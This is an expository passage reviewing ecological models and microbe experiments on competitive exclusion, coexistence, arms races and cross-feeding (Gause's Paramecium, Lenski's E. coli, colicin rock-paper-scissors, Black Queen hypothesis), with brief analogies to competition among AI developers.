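Types can survive an unstable cycle if they interact only with their neighbours. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated three species on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each site holds one individual or is empty. The program repeatedly picks a random individual and one of its four nearest neighbours, and one of three events follows:

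1. Compete: A kills B, B kills C or C kills A, which leaves an empty site.
2. Reproduce: an individual places a copy of itself on a neighbouring empty site.
3. Move: two neighbours swap places, or an individual steps onto an empty site.

Killing and reproduction each happen at rate 1, and movement at rate ε. The mobility is M = 2ε/N, where N is now the number of sites. It is proportional to the fraction of the grid that an individual explores in one unit of time.

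In a well-mixed population, these rules produce an unstable cycle with growing swings. On the grid, different places are at different stages of the cycle, so no species is ever losing everywhere at once. A patch of A expands into B's territory on one side while losing ground to C on the other, and the patches form rotating spiral waves.

Reichenbach and colleagues ran between 500 and 2,000 simulations for each setting, on grids from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites, and checked whether two species had died out after a time equal to N. They found a critical mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. As the grid gets larger, the chance of extinction approaches zero below this value and one above it, where a single species takes over and each of the three is equally likely to be the survivor.

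The threshold exists because higher mobility makes the spirals larger. Their wavelength grows with the square root of mobility. It is 0.21 of the grid's side at a mobility of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and about 0.65 at ten times that mobility. At the threshold it reaches 0.8. Above the threshold, the spirals no longer fit on the grid, the whole population goes through the cycle together, and the swings eliminate two species.

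Because M measures movement relative to the whole grid, coexistence can survive more movement on a larger grid. The critical movement rate is 9 on a grid of 200 × 200 sites and 225 on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000. In a similar model with a large grid, *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) finds that the threshold is reached when 99.8 per cent of attempted actions are moves. If reproduction is much slower than killing, the critical mobility falls in proportion to the reproduction rate. *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2026) finds that it falls further when other individuals influence the contest between two competitors.

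Long-distance connections have much the same effect as movement. Szolnoki and colleagues report that adding enough permanent links between distant sites makes the whole population swing so widely that one type always takes over. But some movement can help preserve diversity. *The Influence of Mobility Rate on Spiral Waves in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games* (Mobilia, Rucklidge and Szczesny, 2016) contrasts bacteria in shaken flasks, where mixing destroyed diversity, with bacteria in the guts of mice, which coexisted only when they could travel between animals. Each gut was a small, well-mixed population that could lose a strain, and migrants could bring it back. Coexistence in space therefore requires separate places whose populations don't rise and fall together, with enough contact to replace local losses but not enough to synchronize them.

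### The Red Queen

In the models so far, the types stay the same and only their numbers change. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that species themselves keep changing because their enemies do. His Red Queen hypothesis is named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each species evolves in response to the other's improvements, so neither gains a lasting advantage.

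This endless change does not always preserve diversity. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three forms. In the fluctuating form, each parasite can infect only hosts with particular genes. Parasites evolve to infect the most common hosts, rare hosts escape and spread, and the parasites then adapt to those. This keeps several types in circulation. In the chase form, hosts keep evolving new traits and parasites evolve to overcome them. Each successful new trait replaces the old one, so diversity within a population falls, although separate populations may diverge. In the escalating form, each side strengthens an existing trait, such as poison in one and resistance to it in the other, and each improvement again replaces earlier versions.

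Ordinary competitors seldom sustain a Red Queen race. Brockhurst and colleagues note that they tend to evolve apart, which reduces the competition between them. A lasting race usually requires that one side exploit the other and that both be under roughly equal pressure to adapt.

The fluctuating form also needs specialized enemies and a supply of new or returning types. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022) surveyed 219 theoretical papers and found that highly specific infection often produces rapid cycles. When parasites differ in how many hosts they can infect, the types often reach a stable mixture instead. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen, 2020) compared simulations of two host types and their two matching parasites. Types disappeared sooner when the total numbers of hosts and parasites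 could change, because chance is more likely to eliminate a type while a population is small. Mutation could restore the lost types and restart the cycle.

### Kill the winner

Hutchinson had suggested that a predator might hold down one kind of plankton and spare another. The "kill the winner" model extends this idea by giving each competitor its own enemy. Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, consider several strains of bacteria that share one resource, each with a virus that attacks only that strain. If B is the density of a strain, V the density of its virus and T the total density of all the bacteria, then

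dB/dt = B(b − eT − pV)

dV/dt = V(βpB − d)

The strain grows at rate b when unchecked, and e is the strength of competition. The virus infects at rate p, releases β new viruses from each infected cell and decays at rate d. Without viruses, the fastest-growing strain would eliminate the rest.

With viruses, the second equation is zero only when B = d/(βp). The growth rate b does not appear, so growing faster does not make a strain more abundant. Xue and Goldenfeld's example has ten strains with growth rates from 0.75 to 1.2. With p = 2, β = 10 and d = 0.5, every strain settles at a density of 0.025. Faster growth only raises the virus density, which the first equation puts at about 0.36 for the slowest strain and 0.59 for the fastest.

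This stable state did not last once chance was included. In a simulation of individual bacteria and viruses, each strain started with only about 25 cells. Strains died out one after another, their viruses ran out of hosts, and the whole community had collapsed by about time 74. Xue and Goldenfeld then let bacteria and viruses mutate into neighbouring strains. At a very low mutation rate, the community still collapsed. At an intermediate rate, one strain after another became dominant until its virus caught up. At a high rate, all the strains persisted in nearly equal numbers.

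To preserve diversity, the enemies also have to be specialized. Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022), in *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, started with one bacterial strain and kept introducing new bacteria and viruses, some of which could attack several strains. In 80 to 90 per cent of the stable communities that formed, each virus had one main host. But when a virus attacked both a fast-growing strain and a slower, more resistant one, the slower strain could eliminate the faster one. Fast growers still lasted longer on average.

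Marantos and colleagues also cite a limit on how much diversity enemies can support. The number of bacterial strains can exceed the number of viruses by no more than the number of independent resources, so with one resource, ten strains need at least nine viruses. An enemy that limits the leading competitor makes room for others, but the next-best competitor can then take over unless it has an enemy too.

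The evidence from the sea is mixed. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* reports experiments in which fast-growing bacteria were less resistant to predators and viruses, as the model predicts. However, Thingstad, Pree and colleagues (2015) say in *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* that strong evidence for or against viral control of diversity has been hard to obtain. They add that viruses that attack particular strains do not directly limit the species, which can remain abundant by having many strains.

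### Races that one side can win

An escalating race lacks the protection that rarity gives in the fluctuating form, where infection depends on a match and a host can escape by being different. Infection in an escalating race depends on whose trait is stronger, so merely being different doesn't help the host. According to Brockhurst and colleagues, such a race can end with the traits settling at a stable level or with one side driving the other extinct. A lasting balance is less likely when the stakes are unequal. A predator that fails loses a meal, but prey that fails loses its life, so selection usually acts more strongly on the prey.

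The arms race between poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them can become uneven. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the newts' poison with the snakes' resistance across western North America and found serious mismatches in more than a third of the places they sampled. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure*, found that the two traits broadly matched where the species live together. But the pattern also followed how the newts are divided into populations, so the arms race may not be the only cause of the match.

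An escalating arms race can become a fluctuating one as escalation reduces fitness more and more. In experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues review, a soil bacterium and its virus first evolved ever greater resistance and infectivity. As the fitness loss from resistance accumulated, the bacteria became less able to evolve more resistance. Different types of resistance and infectivity then replaced one another without either side becoming stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, this fluctuation appeared from the start.

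The race between two AI systems that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled has no such brake, and the trailing system gains nothing by being different.

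## Microbe experiments on shared food, toxins and space

### Gause's excluding and coexisting pairs

In the 1930s, Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, together in tubes. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and started with 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 of the larger *P. caudatum*. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added a fixed dose of one kind of bacterium. The bacteria did not multiply in the solution, so both species shared one daily ration, and Gause regarded each tube as a single niche.

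On the smaller of two rations, *P. aurelia* alone grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone to 64. When the two species were grown together, they were eating all the food by the fifth day, when *P. aurelia* had reached about 65 and *P. caudatum* about 25. After that, one species could grow only at the other's expense. Gause removed a tenth of each culture every day to count it, and the remaining cells multiplied to replace what he had taken. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so each day it regained slightly more than it had lost. In every such experiment, *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared.

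Gause estimated the strength of competition from how much each species ate. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and a unit of *P. aurelia* ate 0.61 times as much as a unit of *P. caudatum*. The two figures multiply to 1, the complete overlap that theory predicts for a single shared resource. With these figures, the Lotka–Volterra equations give neither species an advantage in a full, undisturbed tube. Only the repeated thinning from daily sampling favours *P. aurelia*, because it rewards fast growth. Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) refitted the equations to another of Gause's *Paramecium* series in *gauseR* and found a close match.

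Other conditions could favour *P. caudatum*. The bacterium in these tubes released waste that held it back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* grew faster, but *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better, so the winner depended on whether food or waste limited growth more. Gause saw a similar reversal with *Stylonychia*, another single-celled bacteria-eater. In a thin oatmeal broth, one *Stylonychia* took up as much room as 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly suppressed *Stylonychia*, which had almost no effect on *Paramecium*.

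Gause could predict how strongly two yeasts competed from their alcohol output alone when they grew with oxygen, but not when they grew without it. The yeasts, *Saccharomyces* and *Schizosaccharomyces*, produce alcohol that stops their own growth. With oxygen, their alcohol output implied that a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* should hold back *Saccharomyces* 1.25 times as much as another unit of *Saccharomyces* would, and the growth curves gave the same figure. Without oxygen, the alcohol implied a factor of about 2.1 but the growth curves gave about 3.1, a difference Gause attributed to other waste products.

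*P. caudatum* did coexist with a third species, *P. bursaria*, in experiments that Gause published in 1935. The textbook explanation, as in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, is diet. The tubes contained both bacteria and yeast, and *P. caudatum* ate mainly floating bacteria while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. However, *Ingredients for protist coexistence* notes that *P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cell and may release substances that harm its competitors, which makes it less clear why the two species coexisted.

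A difference in diet can also reduce competition less than it appears to. DeLong and Vasseur (2012), in *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function*, grew *P. aurelia* with another bacteria-eater, *Colpidium striatum*. The larger species ate larger bacteria and the smaller species ate smaller ones. Yet each species suppressed the other about as strongly as it suppressed itself, and the pair produced no more total biomass than expected if they had not divided the food. Different diets alone therefore do not establish that niche partitioning protects a rare species.

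### One sugar and twelve populations

Gause chose species that already differed, whereas the *E. coli* long-term evolution experiment, which Richard Lenski's laboratory began in 1988, started with twelve populations of a single strain of gut bacterium. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that in nine of the twelve populations, two lineages evolved that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, even though a well-mixed flask with one sugar seems to leave room for only one.

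The best-studied split happened after about 6,000 generations. Researchers named the two types L and S because they form large and small colonies on certain plates. L grows about 20 per cent faster than S on glucose and releases acetate as it grows. Both types can eat the acetate once the glucose is gone, but S switches to it sooner. S also survives better when food runs out.

Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explain the coexistence by two biochemical limits. If g is a strain's growth rate on glucose, then

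acetate released ≥ k(g − g₀), when g is above g₀

delay before growing on acetate ≥ h/(g_c − g)

Here k and h are constants, g₀ is the growth rate above which cells must release acetate, and g_c is the growth rate at which switching to acetate becomes impossible. The limit g₀ exists because fermentation, which produces acetate, needs less protein for the same energy and so allows faster growth. The limit g_c exists because fast-growing cells have difficulty reversing the chemical reactions that break down sugar. Halving the gap between g and g_c doubles the shortest possible delay. A fast-growing strain therefore releases acetate and is slow to start consuming it once the sugar runs out.

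This makes each type limit itself. When L is common, the flask contains more acetate, which helps S. When S is common, there is less acetate, and L benefits from its faster growth on glucose. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues started cultures with L-to-S ratios of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10. All three settled at the same mix within days.

They then split a coexisting culture and changed its food. When they added a large amount of acetate, S no longer needed L to supply it, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate and L grows more slowly than S. The acetate result is surprising if one only counts foods, since adding a second food reduced the number of types from two to one. Coexistence depended on the acetate supply rising and falling with the abundance of L.

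A strain that both grew fast and switched quickly would presumably displace both types. To see what could evolve within the two limits, Mukherjee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 50,000 days each, introducing strains with random growth rates. The runs converged on the same pair of growth rates, and a distinct third strain always led to the loss of one of the three. But the simulations assumed that the two limits applied to every strain, so they could not show whether strains might evolve to escape them.

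Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, review experiments on live bacteria in which researchers removed L and S evolved a new L-like type. S strains separated by 30,000 generations of evolution split again in similar ways, through different mutations. When researchers added the new L-like type to a culture of L and S, it lost and the original pair persisted. Because the split happened repeatedly, it is unlikely to have been a lucky accident. However, researchers have examined most of the other split populations in less detail, so the same trade-offs may not explain all nine.

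### How often rarity helps

The L and S types differ in several ways, but even a single mutation can make a strain's success depend on how common it is. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) studied five beneficial mutations from the early generations of the long-term experiment, using strains from earlier work that each carried one or two of them. They labelled the strains with fluorescent proteins and competed them in pairs, starting the focal strain at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the population.

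In about 80 per cent of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was. In about 75 per cent, the advantage shrank as the strain spread, which is negative frequency dependence. Two pairs showed positive frequency dependence, in which the advantage grows as the strain spreads. Biologists had generally treated these mutations as having a constant benefit, so the result greatly widens the range of cases in which a strain's advantage is known to depend on how common it is.

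Part of the cause is how long the sugar lasts. Suppose the sugar supports a hundredfold increase in the population, the ancestor grows at a rate of 1 per hour, and a mutant grows at 1.1 per hour. When the ancestor is common, the sugar lasts ln(100)/1, or about 4.6 hours, and the ratio of mutants to ancestors rises by a factor of 1.58 over the day. When the mutant is common, the sugar lasts only 4.2 hours, and the ratio rises by a factor of 1.52. The mutant gains less when it is common because it has less time to outgrow the ancestor, but it still displaces the ancestor eventually.

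Negative frequency dependence therefore protects a strain only if the advantage changes sign, so that each strain gains on the other when rare. This happened in at least two pairs. Ascensao and colleagues conclude that something other than the shared sugar must have caused these reversals, because running out of sugar sooner can shrink an advantage but cannot reverse it. In their simulations, the measured frequency dependence usually delayed a mutant's takeover by hundreds of generations. Observers who sampled the population during the delay would see diversity, but it would be slowly disappearing.

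The contests also showed that a competitor's record against one standard opponent is an imperfect guide to how it will fare against others. If that record were a reliable guide, one strain's advantage over another would equal the difference between their advantages over the ancestor. In several combinations it didn't, and the discrepancies were typically around 20 percentage points.

### Toxins on plates and in flasks

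Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. A 2002 experiment used them to set up a rock-paper-scissors competition among three strains. One strain made a colicin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The producer killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because the mutation that blocks the toxin also hinders nutrient uptake. The resistant strain outgrew the producer, because it did not have to carry the toxin genes. The experiment is a leading example in *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026), a review of how microbes' positions affect their ecology and evolution.

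The researchers grew this community in three settings for about a week, or 66 generations:

| Setting | Daily transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken flask | A drop of mixed liquid went into fresh liquid | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |
| Static plate | A velvet cloth copied the pattern of colonies onto a fresh plate | All three strains remained abundant |
| Mixed plate | The cloth touched the old plate several times at different angles | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |

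The mixed plate is the important control because it had the same surface and food as the static plate, whereas a flask differs from a plate in many ways besides mixing. Scrambling the colonies once a day was enough to destroy diversity. On the static plates, photographs showed producers advancing into sensitive patches while resistant cells advanced into the producers' territory. The grid models in the previous section predict this pattern at low mobility.

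The experiment had to stop after a week because the sensitive strain was producing new resistant mutants. A mutant that loses little by being resistant could break the cycle, so the experiment left open whether the community would last. Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) also objected, in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, that the three relations were probably unequal in strength. They engineered three strains, Red, Green and Blue, which grew at similar rates but made different toxins. Each strain was immune to its own toxin and to that of one rival, so Red killed Green, Green killed Blue and Blue killed Red.

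In paired contests on plates, Red eliminated Green before day 5 and Green eliminated Blue by day 6. Blue took 7 days to eliminate Red, which made it the weakest attacker. Yet when Liao and colleagues spread all three strains at random on plates, Blue took over at four of the five starting densities. At the remaining density, a small patch of Green survived Red's first attack, and all three strains lasted the full 30 days.

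Blue might have won because it was the weakest attacker or because it was the enemy of Red, the strongest. To find out which, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes so that the cycle ran the other way. Green was now the enemy of Red, but Blue won again. This is the "law of the weakest" from the previous section, in which a weak attacker spares the strain that destroys its own enemy. However, the researchers ran many of the plate experiments only once at each density.

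In their computer model, the weakest strain does not always win. The middle strain usually wins if its toxin is nearly as weak as Blue's. If its toxin is somewhat stronger, all three strains can coexist, and if it is nearly as strong as Red's, Blue wins. Red, the strongest, won only when the strains started in concentric rings with Red in the centre, shielded from Blue. Starting the strains in three separate clusters widened the range of toxin strengths that allowed coexistence. Local interaction can therefore preserve a cycle, but unequal toxin strengths or some starting patterns can still leave a single winner.

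### Forecasting an extinction

Coexistence theory is more useful if it can predict from current measurements which competitor will die out. Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, tested this with fruit flies, which are far larger than microbes but also breed quickly in small containers. *Drosophila pallidifrons* comes from cool highlands in Australia and *Drosophila pandora* from warmer lowlands. Terry raised the temperature from 24°C by 0.4°C per generation and recorded when the highland species died out, with and without its competitor. Some populations also had random temperature swings of 1.5°C in either direction. Each of the four treatments had 60 replicates.

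Under steady warming, the highland flies lasted an average of 7.55 generations alone and 6.07 with the competitor. Terry then used the flies' reproduction and competition at different temperatures to calculate when the niche-overlap condition for coexistence would fail. The calculation gave 8.04 generations, about two more than the observed 6.07. With the random temperature swings, the forecast was 6.57 generations and the observed average was 5.77.

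Both forecasts fell within the ranges containing the central two-thirds of observed extinctions, but those ranges were wide, running from about generation 4 to 9 under steady warming with competition. The theory's central range, from about generation 6.3 to 9.4, did not quite include the observed average. The theory's support for coexistence was strongest at the average time of extinction. The gap between forecast and observation was about 0.8°C, which Terry compares to several decades of warming under most climate scenarios.

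The forecast was also not fully independent, because Terry fitted and tested the model on the same populations. When he left out the main test treatment, the predicted limit rose from about 26.7°C to 27.4°C, with a plausible range of 26.5°C to 28.3°C. When he modeled random variation more simply, the predicted route to extinction included a period of founder control instead of coexistence.

Simulating the populations generation by generation predicted the average extinction times better, at 6.29 generations with steady warming and 5.69 with the temperature swings. But the simulations indicated that competition made little difference, whereas in the experiment it did make a difference under steady warming. Coexistence theory correctly indicated that competition and temperature swings together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. For now, the theory is therefore more useful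 for identifying the causes of a decline than for predicting when a population will go extinct, even with complete counts of the flies.

### Short, closed and well-mixed systems

Many microbe experiments are too short to distinguish lasting coexistence from slow exclusion. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, for example, counts two species as coexisting if both survive for seven days. If two types start in equal numbers and the ratio of the weaker to the stronger falls by 5 per cent a day, the weaker still makes up about 41 per cent of the population after a week. The paper's results also illustrate how hard it is to predict larger communities from pairs. Contests between *E. coli* and each invading bacterium predicted the outcome when yeast was also present, but contests between yeast and each invader did not.

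Closed containers can make extinction look more certain than it is in nature, where newcomers can arrive from elsewhere after a local loss. When Gause added the predator *Didinium* to tubes of *Paramecium*, the predator ate all the prey and then starved. He got the same result in a larger vessel with hundreds of thousands of cells. In another of his experiments, which Mühlbauer and colleagues reanalysed, he periodically added a few individuals of both species, and the populations continued for 17 days. Terry notes that the highland flies could not recolonize a vial after dying out by chance, which probably hastened the extinctions.

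Well-mixed flasks are also unlike most places where microbes live. Bäcker and colleagues report that cells often take up nutrients so quickly that they exchange them only with neighbours a few cell lengths away. In soil, they put the range at about 20 micrometres. Even the open ocean contains particles of sinking debris that each hold a separate community. A single cell often founds the first population on a particle, and its early arrival can influence which species settle there later. Different species can therefore win on different particles, even if one species would win in a stirred flask. This separation preserves variety, but it also gives early arrivals an advantage that a flask experiment would miss.

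Another limitation of the long-term experiment is that every flask receives the same amount of glucose each day, whichever strain is ahead. A leading strain cannot use its success to get more glucose or change the transfer schedule, whereas a leading AI developer can spend its revenue on more chips. The design therefore excludes one of the most likely sources of positive frequency dependence among AI systems.

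## Experiments on cross-feeding and lost functions

In the long-term *E. coli* experiment, the S strain persists beside the faster-growing L partly because it eats the acetate that L releases. This is cross-feeding, in which one population lives on what another releases. It eases competition because the producer is limited by the original food, while the consumer is limited by the supply of waste.

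Cells release useful substances when they expel by-products that would become toxic if they built up inside, when small molecules leak out, and when they die and burst. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, warn against calling this cooperation, because a trait is cooperative only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits the recipient. Elephants, for example, did not evolve to produce dung for the beetles that feed on it.

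### The Black Queen hypothesis

*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains how leakage can also make a self-sufficient population dependent. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which carries so many penalty points that players usually try to avoid it, although someone has to end up with it. A Black Queen function is useful but takes resources to perform, and its benefits leak to others. A cell that loses the function saves those resources and keeps the benefit, provided enough of its neighbours still perform it.

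Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and sterile seawater can accumulate enough within a few hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Most strains of its relative *Synechococcus* have a gene for a catalase, an enzyme that destroys peroxide. None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2012 contained the gene, and the family tree of these bacteria suggests that an ancestor had it and *Prochlorococcus* lost it. *Prochlorococcus* survives because other microbes remove peroxide from the water. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a microbe that removes it from inside its own cell also removes it from the water around it.

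Morris and colleagues compare the benefit of losing a gene, B, with the cost, C. For a mutant that cannot grow at all without help, and whose growth rises in proportion to the help it gets,

B = (Q_A − Q_M)/Q_A

C = (k_M − k)/k_M

Q_A and Q_M are the amounts of a scarce nutrient that the ancestor and the mutant need to build a cell. The neighbours remove peroxide at an effective rate k, and the mutant needs it removed at a rate k_M to grow at full speed. A cell without catalase, which contains iron, needs about 0.2 per cent less iron, so B is 0.002. The mutant therefore spreads only while its neighbours provide more than 99.8 per cent of the protection it needs. The advantage is tiny, but Morris and colleagues calculate that a single mutant's descendants could make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years, if the cells doubled daily and the ocean were well mixed.

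Whether this process preserves diversity depends on which organisms provide the protection. If only the ancestor does, mutants spread until ancestors are so rare that the two types grow equally fast. Both then persist, even when the same nutrient limits their growth. If unrelated species provide enough protection, the mutant can drive its ancestor extinct. The Black Queen hypothesis explains how different species come to depend on one another, but the process it describes can also reduce diversity within a species.

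Losing one function also increases the benefit of losing the next. If a cell needs 100 units of a nutrient and each function uses 10, the first loss saves 10 per cent. After four losses the cell needs only 60 units, so the fifth saves about 17 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that communities may come to consist of many specialized dependants and a few helpers that perform many functions. The helpers' strategy corresponds to "shooting the moon" in Hearts, in which a player tries to collect every penalty card.

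In *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025) measured how well different neighbours protect *Prochlorococcus*. They added peroxide in steps over one day to a total of 800 nanomolar, roughly what sunlight produces daily at the ocean surface. When *Prochlorococcus* grew alone, more than 99.9 per cent of its cells died. About 90 per cent died when it grew with *Synechococcus*, while the peroxide caused no deaths when it grew with *Alteromonas*, a bacterium that feeds on organic matter. By protecting itself, *Synechococcus* therefore also helps *Prochlorococcus*, its more numerous competitor.

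Researchers disagree about how common such dependence is in nature. Hesse and O'Brien report that only 40 to 65 per cent of human gut microbe species make B vitamins, while the rest rely on outside supplies. Many microbes also fail to grow alone in the laboratory, but this may mean only that researchers have not reproduced the right conditions. Experiments that measure dependence directly usually find little of it. However, they can use only species that grow in the laboratory, which are the least likely to need partners.

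### Why producers need a private share

If a function benefits everyone equally, those who perform it use resources that others save, and they decline. Producers can persist if they keep part of the benefit and if each additional unit of that benefit is worth less than the one before. Yeast, for example, digests sucrose with invertase, an enzyme on the cell surface that splits the sucrose into glucose and fructose. Most of these sugars drift away, and a producer consumes only about 1 per cent of the glucose it makes, according to the MIT News article *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*.

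In 2009, Gore and colleagues studied competition between yeast that makes invertase and yeast that does not. A simple model shows how the two can coexist. Suppose each producer releases one unit of sugar, keeps 1 per cent and shares the rest equally with all cells. The benefit is the square root of the amount of sugar received, and making the enzyme costs 0.03. If p is the fraction of cells that produce, the payoffs are

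producer: √(0.01 + 0.99p) − 0.03

non-producer: √(0.99p)

The two payoffs are equal when 0.01 + u² = (u + 0.03)², where u = √(0.99p). This gives u = 0.0091/0.06, or about 0.152, and p of about 0.023, so producers settle at about 2.3 per cent of the population. At 1 per cent, a producer's payoff is 0.111 and a non-producer's is 0.099, so producers increase. At 10 per cent, the payoffs are 0.300 and 0.315, so producers decrease.

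The private share adds 0.1 to a producer's payoff when sugar is scarce because nobody else produces, but only about 0.005 when everyone does. Producers therefore take over if making the enzyme lowers their payoff by less than 0.005, disappear if it lowers it by more than 0.1, and coexist with non-producers in between. If benefits instead rose in direct proportion to sugar, the private share would always add 0.01. Producers would then take over if making the enzyme lowered their payoff by less than 0.01 and disappear if it lowered it by more, with no range in which the two types coexist.

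| Sugar a producer keeps | Cost of the enzyme | Producers in the final population | Final payoff per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | None | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.03 | 2.3 per cent | 0.15 |
| 2 per cent | 0.03 | 10.3 per cent | 0.32 |
| 1 per cent | 0.06 | 0.3 per cent | 0.05 |
| 1 per cent | 0.12 | None | 0 |

Protecting producers from extinction does not keep the community productive. If every cell produced at a cost of 0.03, each would have a payoff of 0.97, more than six times the payoff in the mixed population. The example also does not predict how common producers are in wild yeast. MIT News reports that about 88 per cent of the yeast sequenced in one study had an invertase gene.

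In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017) reproduced the three experimental outcomes with a detailed model of yeast metabolism: producers took over, non-producers took over, or both coexisted. Adding glucose reduced the share of producers and could eliminate them, because non-producers then depended on them less. In a similar model of *E. coli*, a little leakage of an amino acid could support a type that depended on it, but above a threshold that differed for each amino acid, non-producers took over and the community collapsed.

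A mixed population can also be fragile. In a later yeast experiment, Sanchez and Gore suddenly made conditions harsher by diluting their cultures. According to the Technology Networks article *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, every producer-only population survived, but only one of six mixed populations did. Producers and cheaters had coexisted stably before the dilution, so the ability of each type to recover from rarity did not protect the population as a whole from a shock.

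Keeping benefits close to the producer also helps bacteria that exchange amino acids. In *Low initial metabolite production enhances stability in syntrophic bacterial consortia*, Ye, Dunn and colleagues (2026) paired an *E. coli* strain that could not make lysine with one that could not make arginine. Seven of ten pairs collapsed within 27 days. In the three that survived, the strain that needed lysine had initially released less arginine for its partner.

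Ye and colleagues then built new pairs from high-producing and low-producing colonies. The low-producing pairs recovered after dilution and kept growing, whereas the high-producing pairs eventually died out. When the researchers added a strain that made neither amino acid, it declined among low producers at every starting ratio but persisted among high producers. They argue that nearby partners use up small releases of amino acids, while larger releases spread through the liquid and feed strains that supply none in return. High producers also declined faster, so exploitation may not be the only reason for their collapse.

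### When dependence deepens

Partners can become more dependent as they adapt to each other. In *Strengthen or Weaken*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) review an experiment in which *Salmonella* ate waste from an *E. coli* strain that could not make the amino acid methionine. The *Salmonella* evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine as its ancestor. In a related experiment, *E. coli* evolved to release the sugar galactose, even though losing the sugar was in itself a disadvantage. The galactose fed nearby *Salmonella*, which then released more methionine. Because the partners were not thoroughly mixed, the *E. coli* that released galactose received more of the extra methionine than other *E. coli* did.

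Dependence can also deepen when the producer receives nothing in return. *Unilateral cross-feeding constrains adaptive evolution* (Al-Tameemi, Rosazza and Rodríguez-Verdugo, 2026) examines two species from polluted groundwater in Denmark. *Acinetobacter johnsonii* converts benzyl alcohol into benzoate, which *Pseudomonas putida* eats. The researchers grew the two species together and separately for about 800 generations, and gave the *P. putida* growing alone a similar amount of benzoate.

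By the end, *P. putida* had become more dependent on its supplier, *A. johnsonii*. The benefit it received from the partnership had risen from 2.17 to 4.06 on a scale of total growth over four days, and it grew worse alone than its ancestor had. *A. johnsonii* had started with no significant gain or loss from the partnership but now grew slightly worse with *P. putida* than without it.

Living together also seems to have slowed adaptation. *P. putida* growing alone became about five times as dense within 200 generations, but when it grew with *A. johnsonii*, which supplied its benzoate, its density did not significantly increase over the whole experiment. Al-Tameemi and colleagues caution that the larger solitary populations had more chances to produce useful mutations and had benzoate available immediately, whereas *A. johnsonii* released it gradually. Population size cannot be the whole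 explanation, because *A. johnsonii* was equally dense alone or with *P. putida* but accumulated fewer protein-changing mutations when they grew together. The researchers inferred slower adaptation partly from these genetic patterns and did not compete evolved strains directly against their ancestors.

*P. putida* adapted more slowly in the mixed cultures, but in four of the six, several lineages were still present at substantial frequencies at the end. In three of the five surviving solitary cultures, one lineage came to make up at least 80 per cent of the population. The solitary cultures had produced more lineages overall, but a single lineage was more likely to take over.

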